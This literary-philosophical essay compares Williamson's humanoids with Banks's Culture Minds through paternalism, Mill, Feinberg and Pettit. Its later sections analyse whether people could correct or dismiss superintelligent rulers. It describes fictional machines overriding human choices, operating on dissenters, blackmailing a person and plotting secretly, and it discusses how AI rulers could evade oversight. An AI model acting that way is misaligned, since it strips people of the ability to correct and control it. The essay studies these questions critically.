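| Sad or violent art | Take away Aurora's novels, though people on Wing IV made grim art | Ask for a symphony about a war | The scenes at Underhill's home and Sledge's account; *Look to Windward* |
| Altering one's own body and mood | Forbid drugs, ration alcohol, and operate on people who are unhappy | Leave it to each person | Sledge's account; Banks's essay |
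| Reading thoughts without consent | **Silent:** they erase memories, but the story never shows them reading thoughts | Treat it as taboo, though one ship does it | *Excession* |
| Murder | Remove the killer's motive by surgery | Offer treatment and assign a slap-drone | The attack on Sledge; Banks's essay |

The humanoids' treatment of Underhill's son Frank is weaker evidence than it looks. They confiscate his football, boxing gloves, skates, pocketknife and slingshot, and when he runs away, one of them finds him on the road and takes him back to school. But Frank is ten, and many human parents would take away a slingshot. Aurora's archery set is stronger evidence because she is an adult and bought it for herself.

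Besides the plastic blocks, the humanoids offer Underhill soft plastics to shape in place of wood and metal, and "safe equipment" for the game room. A Mind could offer far more attractive substitutes. Wrong Questions' *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a blogger's review, asks whether lava rafting would be any different in a simulation. In the Culture, a simulation can be good enough for a player to forget that the real world exists. A machine that cared only about people's safety and enjoyment would move every rafter into one. The Minds leave the choice to people, whose tastes change. Banks mentions periods when most people gave up physical travel for virtual travel, but when the novels take place, up to a tenth of the population may be travelling in space at any one time.

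The two societies are furthest apart on death. Underhill can't turn on his own bathroom taps, because someone might try to drown himself, and he can't open a window, because someone might jump. In the Culture, people plan their deaths and their friends attend. People there consider it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural, and somebody who wants to live forever may face disapproval, but nothing worse.

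The contrast is less clear for art. In *Look to Windward*, the Mind at Masaq' asks Ziller to compose a symphony to mark the arrival of light from a star destroyed in a war eight centuries earlier. The Mind fought in that war and still grieves over it. The humanoids, by contrast, take away Aurora's whole shelf of novels. Yet Sledge says that art on Wing IV had become a grim reflection of people's futility, and he doesn't say that the humanoids stopped anyone from making it. The story doesn't explain why they took her novels but apparently allowed this art. They may have become stricter in the fifty years after Sledge left, or they may have had no objection to art that reflected people's safe, empty lives, as long as it did not make danger look attractive.

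Both societies use drugs to alter people's moods. The humanoids forbid people to take drugs but give them to anyone who isn't happy under the Prime Directive. The Culture gives people glands that produce drugs and lets each person decide when to use them.

Williamson never shows a humanoid reading a thought. At the workshop door, Underhill fears that the machine can see his secret purpose, but it only asks what he wants. On the last drive home, a humanoid notices that he is unwell. He lies about the reason, and we never learn whether it believes him. If the humanoids could read minds, they surely would, because nothing in the Directive protects privacy, but this is an inference that the story doesn't confirm.

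The Minds could easily read people's thoughts, but nearly all of them refuse to. The exception is the *Grey Area*, a ship in *Excession*. It searches the memory of a sleeping old man who took part in a genocide, then gives him nightmares of his victims' suffering until he dies. Other ships shun it and call it by an obscene nickname. In *Look to Windward*, the enemies who send an assassin to Masaq' don't trust the taboo, so they first hide his memory of the mission from him in case a Mind looks.

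In the murder case, both sets of machines intervene. The humanoids protect Sledge by removing his attacker's hatred and memory of the attack. If a killer declines treatment, the Culture leaves his character intact and assigns a machine to stop him from killing again. This is still a harsh sentence, because he will always have a machine beside him, rather like everyone in Two Rivers.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

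The Minds allow everything in the table that mainly endangers or upsets the person who chooses it: rafting, going without a backup, dying, listening to sad music, and altering one's own body. The humanoids forbid or restrict four of these, and the story doesn't mention the fifth. Both kinds of machine intervene only when somebody wants to kill another person.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force on a competent adult to prevent harm to others, but not solely for that adult's own good. The same rule explains some of the Culture's less obvious restrictions. A would-be emperor can have his own starship, but Contact will follow him to any primitive planet he hopes to rule and stop him from hurting its inhabitants. If parents mistreat a child, including by denying it an education, people close to the family may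 supervise the child's upbringing with a Mind's help.

Harm to oneself is hard to separate from harm to others. A woman who dies on a lava river leaves behind people who grieve for her, and if their grief counts as harm to others, the Minds ought to close the river. The humanoids do treat unhappiness as an injury, so they could justify almost all their bans as protection for somebody's family. Mill answered that other people's distress justifies interference only if the person has also failed in a definite duty, as a father does when he drinks away the money he owes for his children's keep. The Minds seem to use a similarly narrow idea of harm, although nobody in the Culture has written it down as a law.

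The Minds don't always respect people's freedom. In Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), Gurgeh, a bored champion game player, lets a drone help him cheat in a match. The drone then blackmails him into going on a dangerous mission to a distant empire. Readers eventually learn that the Culture's own secret service arranged this. Gurgeh was not a threat to anybody. The Minds manipulated him because they wanted the empire to fall and he was useful.

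The Minds also do a great deal of harm to outsiders. The plot of *Look to Windward* follows from the Culture's covert attempt to overthrow an alien caste system, which Publishers Weekly reads as a probable parallel with American foreign policy. The attempt starts a civil war that kills billions, and an assassin comes to Masaq' to avenge them.

These cases limit the freedom view but don't refute it. The Minds mostly follow Mill's rule when deciding whether to stop one of their own people from doing what he wants. They are much less scrupulous about using people for a cause, which a reader who knew only the essay would probably not expect. But Gurgeh's blackmailers weren't protecting him from himself, whereas the humanoids constantly protect people from themselves.

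### Whether the Minds' tolerance costs them anything

Danger is easier to tolerate when death can usually be reversed. A Strange Horizons review of *Look to Windward* describes the Culture as a place "where no one need ever die". Most people on Masaq' have backups, copies of their minds that can be put into new bodies, and the Mind can pull people out of danger in an instant. Wrong Questions raises the possibility that courting danger on these terms is a kind of cheating. These protections also make the Minds' tolerance much weaker evidence that they value freedom, because a machine with hardly any interest in freedom might let people raft if the worst result was a new body and a few lost days.

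In the earlier example, the swimmer's more dangerous sport had an expected loss of 10. The machine lets her play only if the expected loss is less than 0.1 + *v*, where *v* is the value it places on her having the choice. Suppose that a backup reduces the loss from a fatal accident from 1,000 units to 20, for the fright and the missing memories, and that a rescuing machine can prevent nine deaths out of ten.

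| | Chance of death | Loss if she dies | Expected loss | She may play if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, no rescue | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rescue, no backup | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |

If a Mind allows the sport only to people with backups, it must value their choice at more than 0.1, which is very little. If it also allows the sport to someone with no backup and no hope of rescue, it must value her choice about a hundred times as much, or follow a rule against stopping her.

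Some people on Masaq', known as Disposables, refuse backups but take part in the deadly sports like everyone else. The Mind doesn't insist on copying them first. Their choice is strong evidence for the freedom view, but it would be stronger if the Mind weren't watching and able to save them. They belong in the middle row of the table. The rescues can't be completely reliable, since the Wrong Questions review describes the sports as occasionally lethal.

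The bottom row requires someone who gives up rescue as well, and Banks wrote about one in "The State of the Art", the title story of his 1991 collection. A Culture ship visits Earth in 1977, and a crew member called Linter decides to stay and live as an ordinary human being. He asks the ship to remove his body's Culture enhancements, and it does, though a friend is horrified. Robbers later attack him in New York, and he dies. Williamson's humanoids would not have performed that operation or let him walk around New York afterwards. A single fictional death can't establish a policy for trillions of people, but it shows that Banks did not rely on backups to make the Minds' tolerance painless.

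The Minds let people choose to die at four hundred, although these deaths are certain and the Minds could easily prevent them. This may be weak evidence that the Minds value freedom, because a Mind may agree that a death at that age completes a life and does no harm, and it would then have nothing to weigh against the person's freedom. A better test would be a healthy person of twenty who wanted to die for no reason that anyone else could understand, but Banks did not discuss such a case in the essay.

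The objection that the Minds allow risk because backups make it less serious also has trouble explaining what the humanoids do in Two Rivers. If the humanoids could make backups, they might give Frank his skates back, but they would have no new reason to give Underhill his doorknobs, which were never dangerous. Nor would they return Aurora's novels, which they took because of the subject matter. Backups can explain some of the difference between the Culture's lava rafting and the humanoids' plastic blocks, but a machine that places no value on people doing things for themselves will keep doing everything for them, however safe the world becomes.

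### A value the Minds hold and a right that people have

If the Minds do care about freedom, the people of the Culture benefit from the Minds' preference. This is different from having a right to freedom, because someone who has a right can demand that others respect it, and they wrong her if they don't.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg illustrated this with an imaginary place called Nowheresville in his 1970 essay "The Nature and Value of Rights". Its people treat each other well out of benevolence, but they have no idea of a right, so when somebody treats them badly it does not occur to them that they are entitled to complain. Feinberg thought they would lack something important, because being able to make claims is part of respecting oneself and seeing others as equals.

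The Culture is much like Nowheresville, Joel Feinberg's imagined world without rights. It has no laws for anyone to appeal to. Banks described the status of humans on the great ships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Pets have no right to the run of the house, even if their owners are very fond of them and let them have it.

The *Grey Area* shows what happens when a Mind ignores the usual courtesies. It breaks the Minds' most serious taboo and drives at least one person to his death, an old man on a distant planet who has nobody to complain to. A human murderer would be followed by a slap-drone for life, but the ship keeps its freedom. The other Minds snub it, which is how the Culture punishes bad manners, and some of them later find a use for it.

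A defender of the Culture could say that rights are mostly useful for people who have reason to fear their neighbours, that the Minds have behaved well for thousands of years, and that a society can have rights without laws. The people of the Culture expect the Minds to stay out of their heads, and the other ships are disgusted with the *Grey Area* because they think it has wronged the people whose minds it enters. That is more than Feinberg allowed the people of Nowheresville. But the Minds still decide what counts as a wrong and whether to do anything about it, and humans cannot overrule them.

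The difference between a value and a right looks smaller in Williamson's story than in Feinberg's, because Sledge had something very like a right. His exemption forbade the humanoids even to touch him unless he asked, and no citizen of the Culture has anything so explicit. But only the humanoids, the machines it was meant to restrain, could enforce it, and they ranked it below the Prime Directive.

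## The view that the difference lies in how the stories are told

Readers learn about the humanoids from a frightened salesman and the old man who lives over his garage, but about the Minds mostly from people who like them or work for them. A sceptic can grant that the Minds allow much that the humanoids forbid, and still suspect that readers recoil from Two Rivers and daydream about the Culture because of how the stories are told.

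According to the sceptic, both societies have machines that can watch everybody and that nobody can resist, but readers judge the societies differently because Williamson and Banks chose different witnesses, described the machines in different words and wrote about different days. The strong version of this view holds that readers would judge the two societies alike if they got the facts about both in the same voice. A weaker version holds only that the storytelling exaggerates a real difference.

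The sceptic is right that machines watch people in both settings. The humanoid on traffic duty tells Underhill that its central brain "knows all that happens on many worlds". Alan Jacobs writes in a 2009 New Atlantis essay on the Culture that a Mind monitors everyone on its ship or Orbital to make sure they are content. People there carry terminals, small devices for talking to the Mind, and Gurgeh, the game player, tells a foreigner that this makes it hard to get away with anything.

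Even the reasoning behind the two systems can match. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), an admiring essay, asks why a society would need criminal justice once drones can supervise individuals at all times. The traffic humanoid gives Underhill much the same reason for doing without police. But the Culture uses slap-drones only for serious criminals, while the humanoids would supervise everyone.

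### The machines' manners and the writers' voices

The humanoids coo and purr, and their voices never harden, whatever they are doing. They say "At your service" nine times in the story, including to Underhill in the shop and to Sledge just after one of them breaks the lock on his door. *The Humanoids*, a Kirkus Reviews notice of a volume that pairs the story with the more hopeful novel, describes them as enforcing their directive "gently, impartially, and implacably".

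The Minds make jokes, and their ships have names like *So Much for Subtlety*, *Of Course I Still Love You* and *Experiencing a Significant Gravitas Shortfall*. The last is one of a series of names apparently chosen in reply to a foreigner's complaint that such powerful machines ought to name themselves more seriously. When people on Masaq' start trading favours for seats at Ziller's concert, the Mind there is delighted to find that some have even agreed to go camping. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, Fetlińska (2018) lists highly developed emotions among the traits that Minds share with humans, so a reader can grow fond of a Mind in a way that nobody could of Williamson's humanoid 81-H-B-27.

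Jacobs hears an iron fist in a velvet glove in many of the ships' joking names, and suggests that somewhere there must be a ship called *It's In Your Own Best Interest*. By joking about their power, the ships at least admit to having it, though the humanoids are just as candid when they tell Underhill flatly that they are superior.

These manners are part of the story's world because its characters hear them, but nobody in Two Rivers hears Williamson's adjectives, which are heavily loaded. In the text that Astounding Science Fiction printed, the humanoid in the shop hands Underhill an advertising booklet "with a somehow appalling graceful deftness". Without "appalling", the phrase would describe only skilful hands. Underhill flees from the next humanoid because it greets him by name on the pavement. He fears for his business well before he has reason to fear for his freedom, and as a man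 who sells bad robots, he is hardly a neutral witness to good ones. Williamson never shows the home life of the employee who was glad to quit, or of the woman who returned her android.

Aurora and Sledge also come to hate the humanoids, though both liked them at first and neither had a failing business to protect from them, as Underhill did. This weakens the sceptic's case. Aurora bubbles with praise for the humanoids, but some time later her husband finds her in tears, saying that she loathes every one of them. Sledge liked them even more. He thought of them as his children and helped plan how they would introduce themselves on new planets with as little opposition as possible. Williamson's adjectives may explain why a reader dislikes the machines in the shop, but Aurora is crying about what they have done to her.

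### What Banks leaves out

Banks had trouble finding plots in a society where people have few problems. In Time's interview *Iain Banks*, he gave this as one reason he set many of the stories on "the barbarous peripheries", or in periods of stress and war. SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M* similarly calls lives inside the Culture "not easily made storyable". Readers therefore see rather little of most citizens' everyday lives.

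Banks keeps ordinary life under the Minds mostly out of view, where readers can't find fault with it, but he also puts the Culture's spies, wars and blackmail in the foreground, so his choice doesn't simply flatter the Culture. Williamson does roughly the reverse, showing an ordinary household during the weeks when it has most to lose and leaving the wars that the humanoids ended to a few lines of Sledge's history.

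### The Culture as a dystopia

Some readers have long distrusted what Banks does show. In *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008), a blogger mentioned having seen people call the Culture dystopic. Boris the Brave set out the case at length in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (September 2025). Boris calls the approach "oppositional reading", which means deliberately interpreting a novel against its obvious sense. The essay's two rules are to accept broad claims about the Culture only if events in the books confirm them, and never to explain anything by saying that the plot needed it.

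Boris finds the citizens suspiciously alike. Gurgeh is supposed to be an oddity, a competitive man with little interest in other people, yet he shares nearly all his neighbours' values and would not stand out on Earth. The Culture seems to have no sociopaths and recruits an outsider when it needs one. Boris puts its population five orders of magnitude above Earth's, so expects a much wider range of people. (Banks's figure of thirty trillion is roughly 4,000 times Earth's population, less than four orders of magnitude, but the argument still holds.) Boris concludes that the Minds control what people are like, perhaps through propaganda but more probably through their genes.

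The novels support the description of Gurgeh and the use of outsiders, but they offer much less support for the claim of genetic control. Banks wrote that virtually everyone in the Culture carries altered genes in every cell, but the changes he listed are improvements such as better immune systems, sharper senses and the ability to switch off pain, and none of them makes anyone obedient. One of the essay's readers also objected that in *Look to Windward* two groups quarrel for centuries over a huge cable-car project, which is evidence against uniformity.

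Jacobs has better evidence of control than Boris does. The Minds invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh goes to the empire of Azad and speaks almost nothing but the local language, and a drone notices that his personality is changing. He begins to play the empire's great game in the Culture's way, without a hierarchy among his pieces, only after he has spent some time speaking Marain. Marain is closer to the humanoids' surgery than anything in Boris's essay is. It is far gentler, and people can learn other languages, but it shapes their thinking from childhood and nobody asks for their consent.

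Boris also treats the birthrate as a clue. Most citizens choose to have only enough children to replace themselves, although the technology would let anyone raise an army of clones and teach them to raise more. Since no such army has overrun the Culture, Boris infers that something prevents it. Banks described a convention that each person gives birth to one child, which is enough to replace everybody because anyone can become a woman for a while. He didn't mention any enforcement, and Boris cites no scene in which somebody is stopped from raising an army. There may still be a tacit block, because the army would need ships, and the ships are Minds that could refuse to carry it.

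Boris also doubts that intelligence makes the Minds good, since the novels contain other superintelligences that don't share their values. Some Minds, known as Eccentrics, don't fully share those values, and Boris reads *Excession* as explaining that the Culture destroys the rare Mind that goes fully rogue. From this evidence in the novels, Boris infers that the established Minds stay in charge through force and monitoring, and that they have locked in the values they held at the Culture's founding. The *Grey Area* doesn't fit this theory well, because the other Minds only snubbed it. Boris also complains that the Minds are too diverse for their official motives, but it is hard to see how their values could be both so varied and so firmly locked in.

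The comparison of humans to pets has the firmest support, because Banks made it himself. Boris goes further and calls Special Circumstances, the branch of Contact that runs its secret operations, a sham. The Minds could build artificial agents who would do the job better than any of the characters, so Boris suspects they employ humans for show. The novels give reasons for using human agents, but Boris doesn't find them convincing.

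(The essay originally had one more piece of evidence, involving a ship called *Absconding with Style*. When a reader couldn't find the ship in any of the books, Boris replied that an AI had made it up, and deleted the line.)

Much of this case depends on what the novels leave out, and an omission is good evidence only if we would have expected the novels to mention the thing omitted. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the Culture has violent rebels at home, and thinks a series about agents abroad would have a 20 per cent chance of mentioning them. The chance of no mention is then 80 per cent if there are rebels and 100 per cent if there are none, so the reader's confidence that there are none should rise from 50 per cent to 1/1.8, or about 56 per cent. If Banks had written ten novels about home life, with a 95 per cent chance of mentioning any rebels, the same omission would raise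 it to 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent.

Even this calculation depends on treating the Culture as a real place that Banks reported on. He invented it, so there may be no facts about the parts he didn't describe. Boris's second rule also excludes Banks's explanation to Time, that he went where the plots were.

Boris says that most of the novels take the perspective of the Culture's own members. The first, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), instead follows Horza, a shape-changing mercenary who fights for the Idirans, a species of religious conquerors, because he thinks the Culture's people have surrendered to their machines. Another of Boris's readers thought that this book primes people to see the Culture as the villain. An interviewer for io9 suggested to Banks that he kept writing about characters who were disenchanted with his utopia or had joined its enemies.

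Banks also gave the Culture a critic, Horza. He and Underhill both object to machines being in charge, but Underhill can also point to his bathroom taps, his son's skates and Sledge's bandaged head. If the Minds did such things to their own people, Horza would have every reason to mention it.

Jacobs finds grounds for doubt without reading against the grain, because the stories Banks kept writing about the Culture differ from what he said about it. Banks said that nobody there lacks anything, but the people of Masaq' want concert seats so badly that they reinvent money. He called the Culture nice, but at the end of *Look to Windward* it sends a shape-shifting weapon after an alien killer who works for its enemies. The weapon tortures him to death, then stays to look at the body, although nobody is there to be warned by the killing. Jacobs wonders whether the Culture's paternalism is less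 than wholly benevolent.

A propagandist would have cut that scene. But it is evidence of how the Culture treats its enemies, and its own citizens have nothing similar to fear. The concert scene is set at home, where people miss the music only because the stadium is full, not because a Mind is keeping them away for their own good.

### What the two writers intended

Williamson's memories suggest that the humanoids' gentleness was close to the centre of what disturbed him, so it may be more than a sales technique that a reader can ignore when judging what they do. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery 1991), he described his first three years, spent on a ranch high in the Sierra Madre in Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of a door. His mother was afraid that scorpions, bears, mountain lions or kidnappers would get him, and his father built a crib to keep him off the mud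 floor, which did have scorpions on it. But she kept him in the crib after he needed to get out and crawl, and he called it a "psychological prison". He was frustrated by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them", and he thought that this had left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection.

Williamson made the connection only when looking back much later, so it isn't evidence of what he was consciously trying to do in 1947. The theme he wrote in his notes was that a perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive. He got it from an abandoned story about an astronaut whose robot companion was better at surviving in space than he was. But he told McCaffery that "With Folded Hands" was his favourite of his works and had come out exactly as he wanted. Since no humanoid in the story raises its voice, he evidently meant them to be gentle, even if he didn't yet know why gentleness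 frightened him.

The humanoids' gentleness also affects people's ability to resist them. When the humanoid in his office won't accept his refusal, Underhill storms around the desk at it. It stands still and waits, and he stops, feeling foolish, though he could have hit a machine that shouted back. This is a problem for anyone who finds the Minds' charm reassuring. If kindness makes a custodian harder to resist, then a witty Mind that people love would be harder to resist than a humanoid, if they ever needed to.

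Banks himself wanted to live in the Culture. He discussed the question with CNN's Linnie Rawlinson at the Lincoln Book Festival, in an interview announced in Hachette's *Iain Banks video interview on CNN.com* (16 May 2008). *Would you like to live in the Culture?* quotes his answer: "Good grief yes, heck, yeah, oh it's my secular heaven". He added that this was his own utopia and that he had not surveyed anyone else about theirs. He gave Time the same answer, and said that only fascists, power junkies and people who cared more about money than happiness could find much to dislike.

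These statements show that Banks was not writing a covert satire in which the Minds are tyrants, and that he probably meant the ship names to be fun. An author can also supply facts that the stories omit, as he did with the convention about children. But his approval can't make a society good, and he didn't approve of everything in the Culture. In GamesRadar's *From The Archives*, he said he would like the Culture to live up to the principle that "you should not do these things", but that now and again Special Circumstances decides something needs to be done.

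Williamson's Sledge was just as sincere an admirer of his own creation, until he went and looked.

### The same days in the other voice

On the strong version of the sceptic's view, readers' judgements depend entirely on the narrative voice. If so, swapping the voices and keeping the facts should swap the judgements too, which anyone can test. The humanoids' own sales booklet, with its before-and-after pictures, is a good model for the cheerful voice.

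An ordinary day on an Orbital might have sounded like this if Underhill had lived there:

> The voice always knew when she was awake, and it wished her good morning before she had opened her eyes. It had made the valley outside her window, and somewhere under the grass its engines were running in the dark. Trying to sound casual, she told it she was going to the lava river. It thought that sounded fun, and pleasantly offered to keep a copy of her mind in case she burned. When she refused, it joked about it in the language its kind had invented for her to think in, and wished her luck. She asked it to stop listening. It agreed at once, and she went out alone under the quiet sky, wondering how she would ever know whether it had.

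The Humanoid Institute might advertise a day in Two Rivers like this:

> You can sleep as late as you like! Your attendant will run the bath, open every door and serve a breakfast planned to add years to your life. You'll have no bills, no boss and no more traffic, because we drive. You'll have time to play cards, or walk with your son in the lovely new park where the shops used to be. Your daughter's violin teacher never tires and never plays a wrong note. We have even cleared away those nasty sharp tools. If you're feeling blue, our surgeons can help, and they have never had a dissatisfied patient. "Pretty wonderful," says Mr. S., whose headaches have gone. Households that sign today go to the front of the queue!

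The change of voice makes a considerable difference. Both places hide their machinery under parkland. Banks says in *In conversation with David Conyers* that most Orbitals look rural or wild because the infrastructure is on the underside. The humanoids in the *Doorway Into Time* text put their factories underground to avoid spoiling the landscape. Depending on the voice, this can sound like secrecy or good taste, and the violin teacher can seem like a gift to Gay or the reason she gives up.

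Other facts stay the same in either voice:

| Fact | On the Orbital | In Two Rivers |
|---|---|---|
| A machine normally knows where she is | Yes | Yes |
| She can tell it to leave her alone | Yes | No |
| She may risk her life | Yes | No |
| It may operate on her for being unhappy | No | Yes |
| She could overrule it if it refused her | No | No |

The three middle rows show that the strong version of the view is false. The woman on the Orbital is uneasy all morning, yet she gets everything she asks for. The advertisement stays cheerful only because nobody in it asks for anything the humanoids would refuse, and because it presents brain surgery as a relaxing treatment. A reader who looked into what happened to customers who refused would soon learn about the humanoids' operation on Sledge.

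The weaker version of this view holds up. Much of what seems sinister in Two Rivers, including the watching, the buried factories and the machines that do everything better, is also true of an Orbital, where Banks's readers seldom mind it. They seldom mind the last row of the table either. The woman can reach the lava river only because the Mind doesn't object.

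## The view that both societies leave people unable to overrule their rulers

On a third view, neither the machines' values nor the writers' voices matter, because the machines decide how well people live in both societies. Its supporters suspect that Banks's readers wrongly think the Culture's people are free because their masters treat them well.

### The slave with a kind master

This complaint is about what philosophers call *domination*, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who has done the most to revive the idea, traced it to ancient Rome in an interview with Persuasion. Romans thought being free meant not having a boss, and they illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a master who may legally whip his slaves whenever he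 likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is only the absence of interference, these slaves are largely free, which some people find very hard to accept.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explained what the slaves lack by adapting the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's image of freedom as open doors. For Berlin, a person is free in a choice if nobody has shut any of the doors, including those she doesn't intend to use. Pettit added a doorkeeper who can shut any door when he feels like it. He may never do so, and may even wish he didn't have the power, but everyone who walks through does so with his permission. Pettit's modern examples are a husband whose wife lacks the legal powers he has, and an employer who can fire a worker at will.

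Berlin had used his own argument against an older account by Thomas Hobbes, on which people are unfree only if something prevents them from doing what they want. A prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. The three accounts give different verdicts on people in the two societies:

| What freedom requires | Aurora, who wants her kitchen back | Sledge after his operation | The woman going rafting |
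|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes: nothing prevents what the person wants | Unfree | Free | Free |
| Berlin: nobody interferes with any option | Unfree | Unfree | Free |
| Pettit: nobody could interfere at will | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |

Hobbes's account of freedom handles Sledge's case badly, because it counts him as free once surgeons have removed his wish to escape. Berlin and Pettit disagree only about whether the rafter is free.

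Pettit's test of everyday freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Underhill fails it on his last drive home, when he hurries to tell the humanoid how happy he is. People in the Culture tease their Minds, argue with them and turn down their advice. But the test is whether people have good reason for fear, not whether they feel it. A slave who acts boldly is still unfree, so the citizens' easy manners don't settle whether they pass.

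### How far each kind of machine dominates people

On the second day, in the *Doorway Into Time* text, a humanoid tells Underhill, "You have no choice, really." That same day, the machine in Aurora's house must leave if she asks it to. People could refuse the free trial but not the complete service. On Pettit's account, an offer that someone can refuse gives her one more option, but one that she can't refuse reduces her freedom as a penalty would, even if she is glad of it. Underhill comes to think of the humanoids as angels of a god that has arisen out of the machine, and he wonders if there could be another Lucifer.

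Pettit also thinks domination comes in degrees, and is worse when the powerful party could interfere easily and safely, would find interfering congenial, and has an advantage that is lasting rather than momentary. By these measures the humanoids dominate people almost completely, since they face no penalty for interfering and are never reluctant. A Mind's advantage is just as lasting, but most Minds would be disgusted to read someone's thoughts, and one that did so would lose its friends. The Minds therefore dominate people less than the humanoids do, though still far more than any human government could.

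The Minds look worse in one respect. Republican writers objected to *arbitrary* power, meaning power that follows its holder's discretion, and a Mind has plenty of discretion. The humanoids can't change their order, but unlike bad weather they still dominate people, because they decide what counts as harm. Nobody in Two Rivers could have guessed that they would count novels as harmful. Even an exact order would leave everyone subject to what Sledge wanted when he wrote it, and he no longer wants it.

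### Sledge's lock

Sledge made the Directive impossible for anyone to change, including himself, because he was afraid of what people would do with the humanoids. Governments had already turned his mathematics into a weapon, and politicians had wanted his machines without the safeguards. If he had kept a way to revise the Directive, one of them might have found it or forced him to use it.

Sledge, the inventor of the humanoids, had protected their Prime Directive from misuse. Because a machine can't easily tell a good change from a bad one, the same protection stopped him when he came back to make the Directive less strict. In the 1949 novel *The Humanoids*, other people try to rewrite it.

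He had other options. Suppose each person he trusted with a key had a 20 per cent chance of turning into someone who would misuse it, and the others would use it only for necessary repairs.

| Who can change the order | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance that a needed repair is possible |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 20% | 80% |
| Any seven of nine keyholders acting together | 0.03% | 74% |
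| Nobody | 0% | 0% |

Requiring seven keys out of nine almost eliminates misuse and blocks few repairs. Pettit recommends something similar for constitutions, suggesting that amendments might require more than a bare majority in a referendum. The figures hold only if the keyholders go wrong independently and the humanoids leave them alone. A war could easily make most keyholders go wrong at once, and a machine that can operate on people who want to amend its orders could soon remove all nine keyholders' desire to do so.

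Pettit calls what people need against domination *antipower*. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper that applies his ideas to AI, describes it as reciprocal power over whoever governs one's life. Sledge's exemption kept the humanoids out of his flat for a while, but it was not antipower because it gave him no power over them. The beam he aimed at Wing IV would have given him that power if it had worked.

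### What people in the Culture could do

The Culture has something like democracy. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks wrote that anyone may call for a vote on any issue, and that each person affected, human or machine, has one vote. But a Mind or another supervising machine usually carries out and monitors the result, while the humans involved act mainly as liaison officers.

The Mind that runs Masaq' Orbital controls the climate, the transport and the network on which the inhabitants would debate replacing it. If they voted to replace it, a Mind as decent as the one Banks describes would probably step down. But they would most need the vote if the Mind were no longer decent, and then they could not enforce the result.

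Other Minds might keep a Mind in check. In *Excession*, a group of Minds secretly provokes a war with the Affront, a cruel species that they think the Culture should have dealt with long ago. Other Minds become suspicious and uncover the plot, which is good evidence that one Mind, or a small group, can't do whatever it likes. But humans contribute very little to the investigation, and the plotters use some of them in the scheme. Another ship in the book spends decades secretly filling itself with warships, and most of its passengers can't intervene because they are asleep in storage.

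The Culture's Minds can restrain one another, which makes people safer than they would be under a single ruler, but people are still subject to the Minds, just as a slave with two masters is still a slave. If most of the Minds changed their values together, people would have nobody to turn to.

The Culture's defenders can reply that the Minds have never turned against people, but this record is evidence only against large risks. The Culture is about 11,000 years old. Suppose that the Minds had been in charge throughout, with a 1 per cent chance per century of turning against people. The chance of 110 safe centuries would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 110 times, or about 33 per cent, so the record is compatible with a risk of that size. With a 3 per cent risk per century, the chance would be only about 3.5 per cent. Even at the 1 per cent risk, a person who lives for four centuries could still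 have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the Minds turn.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a more general reason why people could not keep their rulers in check. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. A central bank can be obscure about its reasoning, but legislators can still question it, judge from the inflation figures whether it is doing its job, and replace its governor if it isn't. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it, but all of them depend on overseers who can evaluate what the bank does. With a superintelligent ruler, the checks would all fail together, even if they all remained in law.

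People may be unable to judge such a ruler by results alone, without following its reasoning, because, as Rost points out, a ruler so much cleverer than its subjects could shape the measures they use to assess it. The humanoids do this crudely, by operating on people who complain, so a survey of their patients would find only gratitude.

That leaves the ruler's willingness to accept correction. Rost considers three ways to secure this: the machine could value being corrected, its design could make escape impossible, or it could be too weak to escape. Weakness contradicts the assumption that the machine is superintelligent, and nobody has shown how to design a superintelligent machine that cannot escape. Rost adds that a machine might reason its way to accepting correction because people's trust helps it govern well. The Minds could fit this description, in which case they would accept correction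 for as long as they found the reasoning convincing.

### Yudkowsky's complaint about the main role

Even a ruler that people could dismiss might spoil their lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, made this argument about the Culture in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), part of a series of essays on what would make a future worth living in. He compared the Minds with Aslan, the talking lion of C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children help to overthrow the White Witch, but Aslan defeats her. He had mustered the army before they arrived and could have led it without them. Yudkowsky thought the story would make more sense if the children had won by themselves. He wrote that the Minds are the problem with the Culture, just as Aslan is the problem with Narnia.

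Yudkowsky then had an imaginary objector suggest that the real trouble is Minds meddling with people, which a better society would forbid by law. Yudkowsky replied that this was not what he meant. He asked readers to imagine the same health, wealth, freedom and technology with no Minds to take over the role of main character, and asked whether they would prefer it. The objector protested that nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything else. Yudkowsky answered that the Minds are then a drawback that people accept to get the rest.

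Banks's remedy for feeling useless is the Culture's good works abroad, which Yudkowsky found inadequate for two reasons. Rescuing people can't give life a lasting purpose, because the work ends when nobody is left to rescue. A Mind could also do any human agent's job better and faster, so the humans have what he called "cute little roles". He concluded that although the humans "need to be needed", the Minds don't need them.

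Yudkowsky instead proposed that people become more intelligent themselves, at whatever pace was good for them, before deciding what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it. They might choose to make their children Minds from the start, or to create people who would not feel overshadowed by greater beings. Until then, he thought, any superintelligence should, if possible, not be conscious, so that it would be a powerful tool rather than a rival character. He was reluctant to create a conscious superintelligence on his own authority because nobody could undo it, and because other people might not want to give up the main role.

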